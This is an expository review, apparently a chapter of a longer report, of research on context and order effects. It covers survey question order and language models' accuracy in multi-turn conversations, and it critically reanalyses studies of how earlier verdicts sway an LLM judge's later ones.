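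Large effects between unrelated questions seem uncommon. Schuman and Presser checked 113 attitude questions in a 1971 Detroit survey in which the earlier content varied between respondents. They found significant differences on eight and judged three of these to be real. Smith did the same for 358 questions in the 1988 General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, and judged six differences to be real. Together, these results suggest one unplanned effect in every 40 to 60 questions. The true rate is probably higher, because neither survey changed the order within blocks of questions on the same topic, where order effects are most likely.

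Putting unrelated questions in between does not reliably remove order effects. Some effects persisted almost unchanged through a long run of unrelated questions, although a later analysis of several experiments found that the extra questions did weaken them. Sometimes only the first question after the trigger is affected. When Smith examined 13 institutions listed after the statements about powerlessness, only confidence in the first had changed.

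Small experiments can also miss real effects. Klein and colleagues reran the reporters experiment in 36 samples, often with North Korea in place of the Communist countries. The effect was significant in only 36% of the samples, but it was clear when they combined the data. Stark and colleagues point out that 28 of the samples had fewer than 150 people. They add that some countries may have lacked the difference in attitudes that the effect depends on, in which case a null result there would be weak evidence against the original finding.

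Since researchers can't tell in advance which questions are safe, they try to keep the context the same whenever they compare answers over time. Pew Research Center's *Polling on the deficit* (2013) describes a case where they couldn't. In March 2013, 57% of Americans said that keeping Social Security and Medicare benefits as they were mattered more than reducing the budget deficit. In December, 69% did. But the March survey had asked only about those benefits, while the December survey also asked about military spending and programs for the poor. Its 1,024 respondents got the three questions in random order.

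In December, 63% of people who heard the benefits question first chose to keep the benefits, compared with 72% of those who heard it later. The first group, about a third of the sample, had the questions most similar to those in March, and its result was only 6 points above March's, half of the apparent 12-point rise. Randomizing the order prevented any program from gaining an unfair advantage over the other two, but it could not make the December average comparable with March's. Pew left the trend out of its report and noted the change of context beside the published question.

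## Capability: the same task given at once or over several turns

The best-known experiment on conversation and the abilities of language models splits a single task across several messages, whereas survey researchers study order by moving whole questions around. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models about 600 tasks, presenting each task either all at once or a piece at a time, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Scores were 39% lower on average when the tasks came in pieces. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are out of date, but researchers in 2026 still use the method.

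### Cutting a task into pieces

The tasks came from existing tests. Models had to write a Python function, write a database query, call software functions to carry out a request, solve a school mathematics problem, describe a table in a sentence, or summarise about twenty documents. In one of the mathematics problems, Jay is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. The researchers divided it into five pieces:

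1. How long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Two of them melt every 15 minutes.

After the fourth piece, the sensible answer is three hours. The fifth piece changes the answer to five hours, because eight snowballs melt every hour, so Jay gains only twelve an hour.

The first piece always states the overall goal, and the others make sense in any order. A language model proposed the pieces and reworded them so that each could stand alone. The researchers then ran each task ten times each in its original wording, as a list of the pieces, and as a shuffled list. They dropped a task if either list scored less than 80% of the original wording's score, and two of the researchers reviewed every remaining task.

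For most tasks, GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It sees all the pieces and the conversation so far, picks the piece that fits best and rewords it slightly. If the model under test asks how fast Jay works, for example, the simulated user can reply with the third piece. The simulated user reveals at most one piece per turn, and the model under test isn't told beforehand that the task will arrive in pieces.

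The conversation ends when the model gives a correct answer or the pieces run out, and the model's best answer counts. A model that receives a task in five pieces therefore has up to five chances to answer correctly, compared with one when it receives the whole task at once. The researchers read through several hundred conversations and found errors by the simulated user or the scoring software in fewer than 5% of them, and errors that hurt the model under test in fewer than 2%.

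### Five ways to give the same information

The table shows the five conditions, with average scores out of 100 on the code, database, function-call and mathematics tasks.

| Condition | What the model receives | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | The original instruction | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| One message | All the pieces, as a list | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| Piece by piece | One new piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
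| Recap | Piece by piece, then a final message listing every piece | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| Snowball | One new piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated | 65.3 | 61.8 |

When the pieces arrived together as a list in one message, scores averaged about 95% of those on the original instructions across all 15 models and all six kinds of task. This suggests that models don't do badly on pieces spread over several turns simply because the cutting and rewording lost information. The earlier filter guaranteed some of this agreement, but it doesn't weaken the comparison, because its purpose was to remove tasks with missing information. The three weakest models lost more from the rewording, scoring between 86% and 92% of their original level.

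Repeating the pieces recovered only part of the loss. Snowball messages recovered 18% of GPT-4o's loss and 31% of GPT-4o-mini's. The recap recovered about half of each model's loss, but a real product could not easily use it, because developers cannot predict which of the user's messages will be the last.

### Results by task and model

Every model scored lower on every kind of task when it received the task one piece per turn. Each cell below gives the scores for the whole task, for its pieces listed in one message, and for one piece per turn.

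| Task | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 97 / 89 / 73 | 97 / 96 / 68 | 27 / 21 / 22 |
| Database queries | 93 / 87 / 46 | 97 / 95 / 44 | 64 / 48 / 26 |
| Function calls | 95 / 99 / 63 | 98 / 98 / 36 | 83 / 83 / 46 |
| Mathematics | 92 / 90 / 71 | 90 / 89 / 64 | 64 / 63 / 37 |
| Describing a table | 55 / 54 / 29 | 55 / 57 / 46 | 14 / 16 / 13 |
| Summaries | 27 / 27 / 13 | 31 / 32 / 25 | 8 / 7 / 3 |

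The losses were uneven enough to reverse some rankings. On function calls, Gemini 2.5 Pro led Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, by 15 points when the task was given all at once, but trailed it by 9 when the task was split over several turns. The two models in the experiment that generate reasoning before they reply, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the rest.

Laban and colleagues split 31 tasks into eight pieces each and gave the models those pieces in anywhere from one to eight messages. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both became much less consistent as soon as there were two messages. The researchers conclude that splitting a task over more than two messages makes little further difference. This fits GPT-4o-mini better than GPT-4o, whose gap between good and bad runs grew from 19 points with one message to 49 with two and 71 with eight.

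### Aptitude and unreliability

A lower average can mean that a model can no longer do some tasks, or that it does them less consistently. To separate these possibilities, the ICLR version of the paper by Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) uses two measures based on ten runs of each task. *Aptitude* is the 90th percentile of the ten scores, roughly how well the model does on a good run. *Unreliability* is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, the gap between a good run and a bad one. The paper averages both measures over all the tasks.

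Suppose a model solves the snowball problem in all ten runs when it receives the problem whole, but in only six of ten when it receives the problem in pieces. Its average score falls from 100 to 60. Its aptitude is still 100, because a good run still succeeds, but its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. If it had failed all ten runs with the problem in pieces, its aptitude would have fallen to 0 and its unreliability would have stayed at 0.

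The paper gives an example with ten tasks, each run ten times, in which the same average has different causes.

| Results over ten runs of each task | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole: nine tasks always solved, one never | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| In pieces: six tasks always solved, four never | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| In pieces: nine tasks solved six or seven times each, one never | 60 | 90 | 90 |

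The real results looked more like the last row. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. GPT-4.1's aptitude, for example, fell from 82 to 71 and its unreliability rose from 14 to 47. When a task was given piece by piece, good and bad runs of it typically differed by about 50 points.

These measures are coarse for tasks with only right or wrong answers. With the usual percentile calculation, a model that succeeds in eight out of ten runs and one that succeeds in two both get an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. A small loss of aptitude can therefore accompany a large fall in the chance of success. The small loss does show that the models could still solve most of the tasks some of the time, which supports the researchers' advice that users start a new chat with all the requirements in one message if a conversation goes wrong.

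Making the models less random did not solve the problem. With the temperature at zero, GPT-4o's unreliability on tasks given all at once fell from 17.8 to 2.8. On tasks given over several turns, it was still 29.7, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. The small amount of randomness that remains can change an early reply, which then changes the rest of the conversation.

### Why the models went wrong

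Laban and colleagues think models answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on those assumptions even after the user supplies the facts. In the code and mathematics conversations, models scored an average of 30.9 when they first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they waited until the final fifth.

This comparison may exaggerate the benefit of waiting. The timing wasn't assigned at random, so models may have waited more often on tasks they would have solved anyway. A conversation also ends as soon as an answer is correct, so a correct first attempt is always in the last turn. If the researchers measured progress against the turns that actually took place, every correct first attempt would count as late.

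The answers also grew longer as conversations went on. Final attempts at code, database queries and summaries were 20% to 300% longer than answers given when the whole task was given at once. Even correct programs were 27% longer, as one would expect if a model adds to an old draft instead of starting again.

Longer replies were associated with lower scores. The researchers compared runs of the same model on the same task, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the result. On code, the 20% of runs with the shortest replies averaged 55.3, and the 20% with the longest averaged 42.5. The pattern held for every kind of task except function calls, five of the six in total. Longer replies may not be the cause of the lower scores, because a model that is already doing badly may write more.

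Models also underused information from the middle of the conversation. In the summary task, the user supplied new documents at each turn. By the eighth turn, 20% of the model's citations were to the newest documents and 8% were to documents from the second or third turn.

### How much of the loss comes from the history

A model that receives the snowball problem in pieces, rather than all at once, has to solve it and also decide whether to answer or ask a question, detect when a new fact overturns an old answer, and combine facts from several messages. It has no way to identify the last piece, so it may respond to that piece with a question and never give an answer. A person might also do worse under these conditions.

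The recap condition helps to separate the effect of the history from these extra demands. Its final message contains the same information as the single message in the one-message condition, so the main difference is the history before it. With that history, GPT-4o scored 14 points lower and GPT-4o-mini 18 points lower, about half of what each lost when it received one piece at a time. In the notation used earlier, this is close to comparing s(q, h) with s(q, empty). The comparison probably understates the effect of the history, since models in the recap condition could also answer correctly in earlier turns. However, the recap message includes a statement that the model's earlier solutions were wrong, which may itself affect the scores.

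Li and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". This raised scores by an average of 0.027, only about a seventh of the average loss across their five models (0.186). On tasks with right or wrong answers, the change turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.149 lower without its earlier replies, while the other four models did better.

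The shorter history does not explain the gains. In a subset of 264 conversations, Li and colleagues also repeated "Acknowledged" until it was about as long as the original reply. The score rose by 0.068, compared with 0.069 for a single "Acknowledged".

Huang and colleagues ran a similar test on 103 of the mathematics problems from the original experiment. Accuracy partly recovered when they removed the model's earlier replies. In some of the problems the model solved only after this change, it had previously invented a detail early on and kept using it, or had decided that the problem was impossible. Since the recovery was only partial, some of the loss must come from the way the user gives the information.

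Splitting a task over several turns does not necessarily make a model perform worse. Laban and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate ten-sentence German documents, either all at once or with two new sentences per turn. Neither model did worse over several turns. New sentences add to a translation but rarely change the part already translated, whereas a new fact in a math problem about snowballs changes the whole answer.

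The simulated user limits how far the 39% applies to real use. Laban and colleagues believe real conversations would go worse, because their simulated user never gets frustrated, misunderstands a term or leaves out a necessary fact. But real users also give several requirements at once, and they can say when they have finished. The experiment shows that this kind of conversation can cause a large loss, but not how often such conversations occur.

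### Unrelated history before a complete question

Another way to isolate the effect of history is to keep the question complete and change only what comes before it. Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context*, using 198 graduate-level, four-option science questions. They tested six models with no history and with histories of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. The histories consisted of other people's conversations with chatbots or quiz questions with the answers filled in.

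Unrelated chat reduced accuracy modestly, by 3.5% to 13% of its original level with the longest histories, depending on the model. Most of the loss came early. GPT-4o scored 52.4% with no history, 45.3% after 4,000 tokens and 45.8% after 64,000. The ranking of the six models did not change.

The quiz histories could have a much larger effect, depending on where the instructions on how to answer appeared. They were given only at the start of the conversation in one version and repeated just before the science question in the other. The table shows accuracy after 64,000 tokens of quiz questions on non-science subjects such as history and law.

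| Model | No history | Instructions only at the start | Instructions repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 54.5% | 46.0% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 35.5% | 51.0% |
| Gemini Flash | 47.6% | 12.8% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.1% | 20.5% | 41.6% |
| Claude Sonnet | 41.2% | 19.0% | 36.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 36.5% | 31.5% | 34.5% |

The 73% drop in the paper's abstract is Gemini Flash's fall from 47.6% to 12.8%. This is poor evidence that the model lost its knowledge of science, because guessing would score 25%. Hankache and colleagues read the answers and found that the main problem was formatting. Models often chose an option but wrote it in a form the scoring software did not recognise. Repeating the instructions removed most of the loss for five of the six models, and the sixth, Claude Haiku, had lost little.

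A badly formatted answer might not bother a person reading it, but it would be a failure for a company whose software has to process it. Repeating the instructions therefore suits a test of scientific knowledge, but not a test of whether a model still follows its system prompt after a long conversation. The choice can also change how models rank. Claude Sonnet scored well below Claude Haiku when the instructions came only at the start, but slightly above it when they were repeated.

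### Removing replies from real conversations

In the experiment that split a task into pieces, every message belongs to one task. Real conversations also change subject, and a user may no longer need the earlier replies. Huang and colleagues blanked out the earlier replies in their 350 real conversations of five to ten exchanges each, and also tried other ways of shortening the history. GPT-5 compared each reply based on a shortened history with one based on the full history.

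Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary gave quality comparable to using the full history for three of the four models, as did keeping only the latest exchange. Deleting the whole history lowered quality for all four. "Comparable" here includes cases where the full history was clearly better, but by a small margin.

Those histories contained replies that the tested model hadn't written. Huang and colleagues instead used each model's own replies and tested the effect of removing them. Two small open models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, did better without their earlier replies. Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 did better with them, mainly when the user was following up on something. When the user made a new request, the earlier replies made little difference to those two models.

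GPT-5.2 was by far the strongest of the four, so these results do not support removing the replies in every case. The researchers instead trained a simple program to decide at each turn whether to include GPT-5.2's earlier replies. With this program, GPT-5.2 kept over 99% of its full-history performance while using 87% of the tokens.

Huang and colleagues describe one example of a carried-over error in which a user asked for code to group data with a method called UMAP and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. When the history included its earlier code, the model kept a UMAP setting and introduced a bug, but it wrote a correct program without that code.

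### Results for models of 2026

Li and colleagues came closest to repeating the original experiment, because they tested newer models alongside GPT-4o, which was in the original. GPT-4o lost 0.193 when tasks came in pieces. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.137, about 30% less but still substantial, while DeepSeek V3.2 lost 0.211, slightly more than GPT-4o.

Luna's 14-point loss is not directly comparable with the figures from 2025. GPT-4o lost an average of 28 points out of 100 in the original experiment and only 19 in the repetition. Li and colleagues scored only the final answer, set the temperature to zero and used a somewhat different set of tasks. Much of the difference between Luna's 14 points and GPT-4o's original 28 therefore comes from the test.

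*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) uses harder conversations. The user reveals facts gradually, but also changes some of them (New York becomes Brooklyn, for example) and sometimes finishes one task and moves on to a related one. Each of these happens twice, and the conversation always ends with the original task, so the original test can score the result. A script supplies the user's messages. The table gives the percentage of tasks the model solved when it received them at once and when they came at the end of such a conversation.

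| Model | School mathematics | Database queries | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 98 → 82 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 99 → 83 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| GPT 5.5 | 99 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 → 82 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |

On school mathematics, the loss did not shrink between GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.5, although all the models solved nearly every problem when given it at once. GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost much less on software repair, but there were only 50 software tasks, so Gemini's two-point drop represents one task.

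GPT 5.1's zero reflects the test's limit of 100 actions per turn, where an action might be searching a file or running a program. The model often reached this limit before it finished. DeepSeek V3.2 did no worse over several turns on the same tasks, but Tack and colleagues had allowed it 200 actions per turn because it tended to reach the limit.

By September 2026, the gap had narrowed for some models and tasks but had not closed. These results cannot show whether the remaining loss has the same causes as in 2025, especially because Tack and colleagues added changes of mind and changes of task.

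Researchers disagree about how to close the gap between single-message and multi-turn performance. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that the models have the ability but misunderstand what the user wants, and that making them larger will not be enough. It proposes adding a second component that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions before the model answers. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) instead changed the model itself. They gave one copy of a model the whole task at once and trained another copy, which saw the task over several turns, to match the first copy's behaviour. After this training, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

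Because the teacher was no more capable than the student, this result supports the view that the student already had the ability. It also suggests that a model can learn to use that ability without a second component to rewrite the messages. Chen and colleagues report that the largest models still have the gap, but their own experiments cover only small models.

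## Judgment: a model's earlier verdicts and its next one

Companies use language models to review code, moderate comments and mark exam answers, and researchers use them to grade other models' answers. The verdict on one item should not depend on the verdicts before it. But developers often send many items through one conversation to save tokens, so the model judges each new item with the earlier items and its verdicts on them in context. Any influence from those verdicts differs from sycophancy, because no user has expressed an opinion for the model to agree with.

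### Ten rejections and the next item

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), short for "accumulated message effects on LLM judgments", tested this with 12 models from five providers and about 84,000 requests. The models answered three yes-or-no questions: whether a piece of code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was a healthy choice. Each question had 21 test items, of which Temkit designed seven to be clearly good, seven to be borderline and seven to be clearly bad.

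The models judged each item ten times in a fresh context and ten times after each kind of history. Each history contained 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier items with their verdicts, which were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Temkit constructed these histories, so they were borrowed, and their verdicts were accurate.

Temkit reports an average score of −0.054 and describes it as a shift of about five percentage points towards "no", but the score's definition supports that direction only for mostly-"yes" histories. The score is the share of answers that match a target after the history, minus the share that match it in a fresh context. The target is "no" for the mostly-"no" and balanced histories, but "yes" for the mostly-"yes" histories. A negative score therefore means more "yes" answers in the first two cases and fewer in the third.

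| History | Target | Published score | Change in "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | "no" | −0.113 | up 11.3 points |
| Balanced | "no" | −0.101 | up 10.1 points |
| Mostly "yes" | "yes" | +0.053 | up 5.3 points |

All three histories made "yes" more likely, by about nine points on average. The published figure is smaller because it averages two decreases in "no" with one increase in "yes", which partly cancel out.

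Other results in the paper show a shift in the same direction. Temkit lists five comments that GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, rejected ten times out of ten in a fresh context and approved ten times out of ten after a mostly-"no" history. On the code task, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B were both more likely to begin their answer with "yes" after every history tested than in a fresh context.

"Yes" answers rose more after a run of "no" than after a run of "yes", which counts against Temkit's argument that a history pulls later answers towards its prevailing verdict. The results fit a general rise in "yes" after any series of judgments, combined with a contrast effect that pushes answers away from earlier verdicts. The contrast was larger on borderline items. According to Temkit's regression, "yes" answers to these rose by about 21 points after mostly-"no" histories, 16 after balanced ones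 and 4 after mostly-"yes" ones.

Temkit found that scores for the same items moved 1.52 times as far after mostly-"no" histories as after mostly-"yes" ones, counting movement in either direction.

### Which verdicts changed, and after how much history

The majority verdict differed from the one in a fresh context in 15% of the combinations of model, item and history. The rate was 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals. It may be highest for code because "ready for production" is a vaguer standard than "healthy".

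The shift was also larger when the model was less certain. It averaged −0.135 for items on which a model's ten fresh answers were most evenly split, and −0.041 for items on which all ten agreed. Cohen's d, the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts, was −0.36 for the first group and −0.15 for the second, against −0.17 overall. But all ten answers agreed in 88% of the cases in this analysis, so these cases still account for about 70% of the total shift.

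Longer histories had no greater effect than shorter ones. Across 5, 10, 20 and 50 earlier items, the correlation between length and score was −0.001. The effect must therefore build up mostly within the first five items, but Temkit didn't test histories of fewer than five. There were small exceptions. The effect of balanced histories grew slightly with length, and Llama 3.2 3B's probability of beginning with "yes" was 0.13 higher after 50 mostly-"yes" items than after five.

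For two models on the code task, Temkit also replaced the 50 earlier judgments with 50 factual questions and answers, such as one about the capital of France.

| | Fall in "no" after 50 balanced judgments | Fall in "no" after 50 factual answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 30 points | 5 points (not significant) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45 points | 18 points |

Most of the shift therefore came from having judged other items, and much less from having a long conversation of any kind.

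The same figures also undermine Temkit's conclusion that five biased exchanges are enough to produce the effect wherever they appear. In a further experiment, Temkit placed five exchanges from the mostly-"no" condition among 45 balanced ones, at the start, at the end or spread throughout, and the scores were almost the same (−0.36, −0.39 and −0.38). But 50 balanced exchanges gave an average of about −0.375 for the same two models and task, so the balanced exchanges alone could have produced the whole effect.

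### Why judging might make a model more lenient

One possible reason is that the histories worked as examples. In a fresh context, GPT-4.1 Nano gave "yes" an average probability of only 13% on the code items, although Temkit intended a third of them to be clearly good. A model that has seen correct verdicts on other code may better understand what "ready for production" means in the question. If so, some of the changed verdicts could be more accurate, but the score wouldn't show this because it measures only how far answers move.

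The contrast effect could come from the items instead of the verdicts. Because the verdicts were accurate, a history of mostly "no" verdicts was also a history of mostly bad code, which may make mediocre code look better. Temkit cites a 2024 experiment by Nuo Chen and colleagues in which models that had seen high-quality documents judged later ones more strictly. To separate the two explanations, a tester would have to change the verdicts and keep the items the same.

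To test whether the word "no" or the act of rejecting mattered, Temkit asked "Should this code be rejected?", so that "yes" meant rejection. With 21 items and two models, the results were too uncertain to tell which.

### Missing replies

The software could not classify 7% of the replies as "yes" or "no". Most of these came from Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6, which often gave conditional answers such as "This depends on…". Temkit calculated that d would shrink from −0.17 to about −0.03 if every unclassified reply had gone against the reported effect. If they had all gone the other way, it would have grown to −0.32. Neither extreme is likely, but the size of the effect is less certain than its published interval (−0.21 to −0.13) suggests.

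Replies were also missing more often in fresh contexts (9.7%) than after a history (6% to 7%). A model that has just seen several plain verdicts may be more likely to give one, so part of the measured shift could be a change in format.

Averaging the two targets also makes models hard to compare, because a small score could mean either that a model's answers barely moved or that they moved in opposite directions on the two targets and cancelled out. Ten of the 12 models had scores significantly different from zero. GPT-5.2's d (−0.17) was smaller in magnitude than GPT-4.1 Nano's (−0.34), but its answers didn't necessarily move less.

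### Changing one word of the history

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) changed only the earlier answer in each conversation. It tested 22 open-weight models, from 0.5 to 73 billion parameters, on 120 subjects such as chess, tomatoes, penguins and lawyers. Each subject had six yes-or-no questions, and every ordered pair of questions about the same subject made a short conversation, for 3,600 in all.

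In one conversation, for example, the user asks "Is chess a sport?", the model's reply is "Yes", and the user then asks "Is chess physically demanding?" In the matching conversation, the reply is "No". Armstrong inserted these replies and checked that the two inputs differed in exactly one token. Smith could only compare people who had chosen different first answers.

*Coupling* is the difference that the first answer makes to the log-odds of "yes" on the second question:

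coupling = log-odds after "Yes" − log-odds after "No"

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". Suppose a model has an 80% chance of calling chess physically demanding after an earlier "yes", and a 60% chance after an earlier "no". The odds are 4 and 1.5, their logarithms are 1.39 and 0.41, and the coupling is the difference, 0.98. A positive coupling means assimilation, and a negative one means contrast.

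A large coupling may not change any answers. If the two probabilities were 99.9% and 99%, the coupling would be 2.31, more than twice as large, but the model would almost always say "yes" in both cases. This matters because, in models trained to follow instructions, about two-thirds of the test pairs had a second question that the model would answer with at least 99% confidence when asked it alone. Even so, changing the first answer shifted the probability of "yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the 22 models, and by 71 points in the other, the smallest Qwen3 model.

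In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, most pairs had negative coupling (contrast), meaning that an earlier "yes" made another "yes" less likely. In the three base models, which had no instruction tuning, most pairs had positive coupling.

It is reasonable for a model's earlier answers to have some effect on its later ones. A model that has called a tomato a fruit has a good reason not to call it a vegetable, and someone who calls most lawyers honest should probably call them trustworthy. Armstrong measured how strongly one answer affects another but did not assess whether that effect is justified.

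### A shared direction inside the models

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers. Armstrong recorded this list at the first answer, once for "Yes" and once for "No", and subtracted one from the other. The difference is the question's *commitment direction*. It shows how the choice of answer changes the model's internal state before the second question is asked.

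The more similar two questions' directions were, the more positive their coupling tended to be. For subjects that Armstrong had not used to choose where in the model to look, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across models. It was still 0.27 to 0.68 after controlling for similarity in the questions' wording.

Averaging the directions over many questions gives one direction that the topics share. Armstrong removed it by setting the model's state along that direction to its usual value in ordinary text, across a range of layers. This left at most 15% of the coupling in any of the instruction-tuned models, whereas removing a random direction left at least 75%. The shared direction is therefore necessary for most of the effect, and a direction linked only to chess or food would not explain that.

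Removing it can damage the model. When Armstrong first removed it, Gemma-2-27B became about 15 times worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity. Most of the damage came from changing the first token of the input, which gets disproportionate attention in many models. When Armstrong left that token unchanged, perplexity rose by at most 1.3% in 18 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, and by 10% in Gemma-2-27B.

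Removing the direction also changed Qwen3-4B's answers to 34% of the questions and Qwen3-1.7B's answers to 40% when each question was asked on its own, with no earlier answer to influence it. The direction seems to reflect part of these models' general tendency to say "yes" or "no" as well as the influence of an earlier answer. Removing it is useful for studying carryover, but a tester who used this method to correct a grader might change the grades for reasons unrelated to carryover.

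### How a system prompt can reverse the effect

The first answer shifts the model's state in a similar direction whatever the second question is, but this shift can affect different questions in opposite ways. Armstrong moved the model's state by the same small step along this shared direction, which made "yes" more likely for some second questions and less likely for others. Whether the coupling between the two answers was positive or negative depended largely on the second question and little on the size of the shift the first question produced.

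Instruction tuning made the opposite response more common. The step never lowered the chance of "yes" in the base version of Mistral-7B, but it did so for 49% of questions in the instruction-tuned version. The share also rose in the other two base and tuned pairs.

The system prompt can have a similar influence. In the main experiment, it told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a survey. Armstrong repeated the test on six models with a prompt that described a helpful assistant. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the share of pairs with positive coupling rose from 12% to 81%, so most pairs switched from contrast to assimilation.

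Armstrong traced the change to attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The ten heads most responsible for the effect under the survey prompt pushed answers in the opposite direction under the assistant prompt. In the other five models, the same heads still accounted for 52% to 88% of the coupling. The experiment doesn't explain why this prompt had such a large effect on this model.

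These models had to give one-word answers, and Armstrong turned off the reasoning mode in the Qwen3 models that have one. There was also only one earlier answer, compared with five or more in Temkit's experiment. The results are good evidence that a single earlier verdict can affect the next one and that the direction of the effect depends on the prompt. They are weaker evidence about how a large commercial model behaves after reasoning through fifty items.

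### Asking during the evidence or after it

A judge can also reach a verdict gradually, as evidence on one case comes in. Psychologists distinguish *primacy*, where early evidence has more influence, from *recency*, where late evidence does. People may show one or the other depending on whether they update their opinion as the evidence arrives or only at the end. *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* (Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths, ICLR 2026) tested whether question timing affects language models in the same way. Many models diverged from the human pattern, and newer models had stronger positional biases than their predecessors.

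*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) used six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one passage suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. In a random half of the trials, the models gave one rating, at the end. In the other half, they also gave a rating after the first passage, and that rating stayed in the conversation. The paper's human ratings came from an earlier experiment with judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people without legal training.

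The table shows the average final ratings.

| | One rating, innocence last | One rating, guilt last | Two ratings, innocence last | Two ratings, guilt last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.54 | 5.38 | 4.00 | 5.77 |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.77 | 4.24 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 5.02 | 4.75 | 5.35 |

People, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 all showed a recency effect: they gave higher ratings when the evidence of guilt came last. The extra rating increased the difference between the two orders from 0.84 to 1.77 points in people, from 1.23 to 1.80 in GPT-4o, and from 0.23 to 0.60 in GPT-5.2.

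However, asking for an interim rating of the defendant's guilt affected GPT-4o differently from people. It moved people's final ratings further towards whichever evidence came last, down after evidence of innocence and up after evidence of guilt. It raised GPT-4o's final ratings in both cases. GPT-5.2 was closer to the human pattern, since its ratings rose when evidence of guilt came last and barely changed when evidence of innocence did.

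Bessis and colleagues compared two OpenAI models and found a smaller order effect in the newer one, while Cekinmez and colleagues found stronger biases in newer models. The two studies used different tasks, and a comparison of two OpenAI models is weak evidence about models in general. At most, the results show that a newer model is not necessarily safer to use as a judge.

Telling GPT-4o to take its time and reason carefully reduced its order effect only slightly, by 0.32 points. The model still had to reply with just a number, so it could not write out any reasoning.

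Actual reasoning may help more. In *Counting on Thinking* (2026), seven models saw a sequence of letters and had to decide which of two letters appeared more often. The last letters had far more influence than the middle ones when the models answered immediately, but every position had nearly equal influence when they generated reasoning first. The sequence and history were the same in both cases, so the difference arose after the last letter. However, counting letters is much simpler than weighing testimony, and the task contains no earlier verdicts to carry over.

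### Grading many items in one conversation

Suppose a benchmark uses a model to mark answers as acceptable or not, and the model grades all of one system's answers in a single conversation. A strong system's history will be mostly "yes", and a weak system's mostly "no". Each system then gives an equally good borderline answer, which the grader would accept half the time in a fresh context. If Temkit's estimates for borderline items applied, the grader would accept the strong system's answer 54% of the time and the weak system's 71%. It would accept the weak system's answer 17 percentage points more often because that system's other answers were bad.

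Using the same question order for both systems would not prevent this, because the histories would still contain different answers and verdicts. Mixing the two systems' answers in random order would stop either from having a consistently more favourable history. But the verdicts could still differ from those in a fresh context, as they did after Temkit's balanced histories. A score from answers graded in a mixed sequence is therefore not comparable with an older score from answers each graded in a fresh context.

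Temkit also tested what happens when a model's own verdicts accumulate. Three models judged all 21 items for a task in one conversation. With the good items first and the bad ones last, the share of "no" verdicts rose from 7% to 100%, which Temkit presents as evidence of drift. But the share reached 100% just as the clearly bad items began, so the models might have given the same answers in fresh contexts, as an appendix acknowledges. With good and bad items interleaved, there was no significant trend, but the verdicts still differed overall from those given in fresh contexts.

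Temkit mainly recommends giving each item a fresh context when a wrong verdict would have serious consequences, which requires the tester to resend the grading instructions each time. The paper also suggests a way to resend them less often, which is to use fresh contexts only for items on which the grader is uncertain. But most of the total shift came from items whose verdicts were unanimous in fresh contexts, so this would leave much of the problem in place.

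Grading each item in a fresh context makes the verdicts independent but not necessarily correct. If earlier examples help a grader understand the standard, the tester can put the same few marked examples before every item. Each item then has the same history, and one system's answers don't influence another's marks. The tester should still compare the verdicts with human marks, since a poor choice of examples would shift every score.

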